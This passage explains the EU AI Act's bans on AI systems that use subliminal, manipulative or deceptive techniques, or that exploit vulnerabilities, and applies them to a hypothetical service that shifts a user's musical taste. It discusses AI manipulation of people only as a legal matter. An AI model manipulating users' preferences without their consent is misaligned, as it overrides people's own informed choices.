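The draft of the European Union's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quoted in 2022 would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It bans using any of these techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate rule bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

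The Act would probably not help Omar. It concerns distorted behaviour and harmful decisions, and coming to like Brahms is unlikely to count as significant harm, whatever the service's reasons. This prohibition also doesn't require a service to ask people before changing their tastes, so Ashton and Franklin's proposal would go well beyond it.
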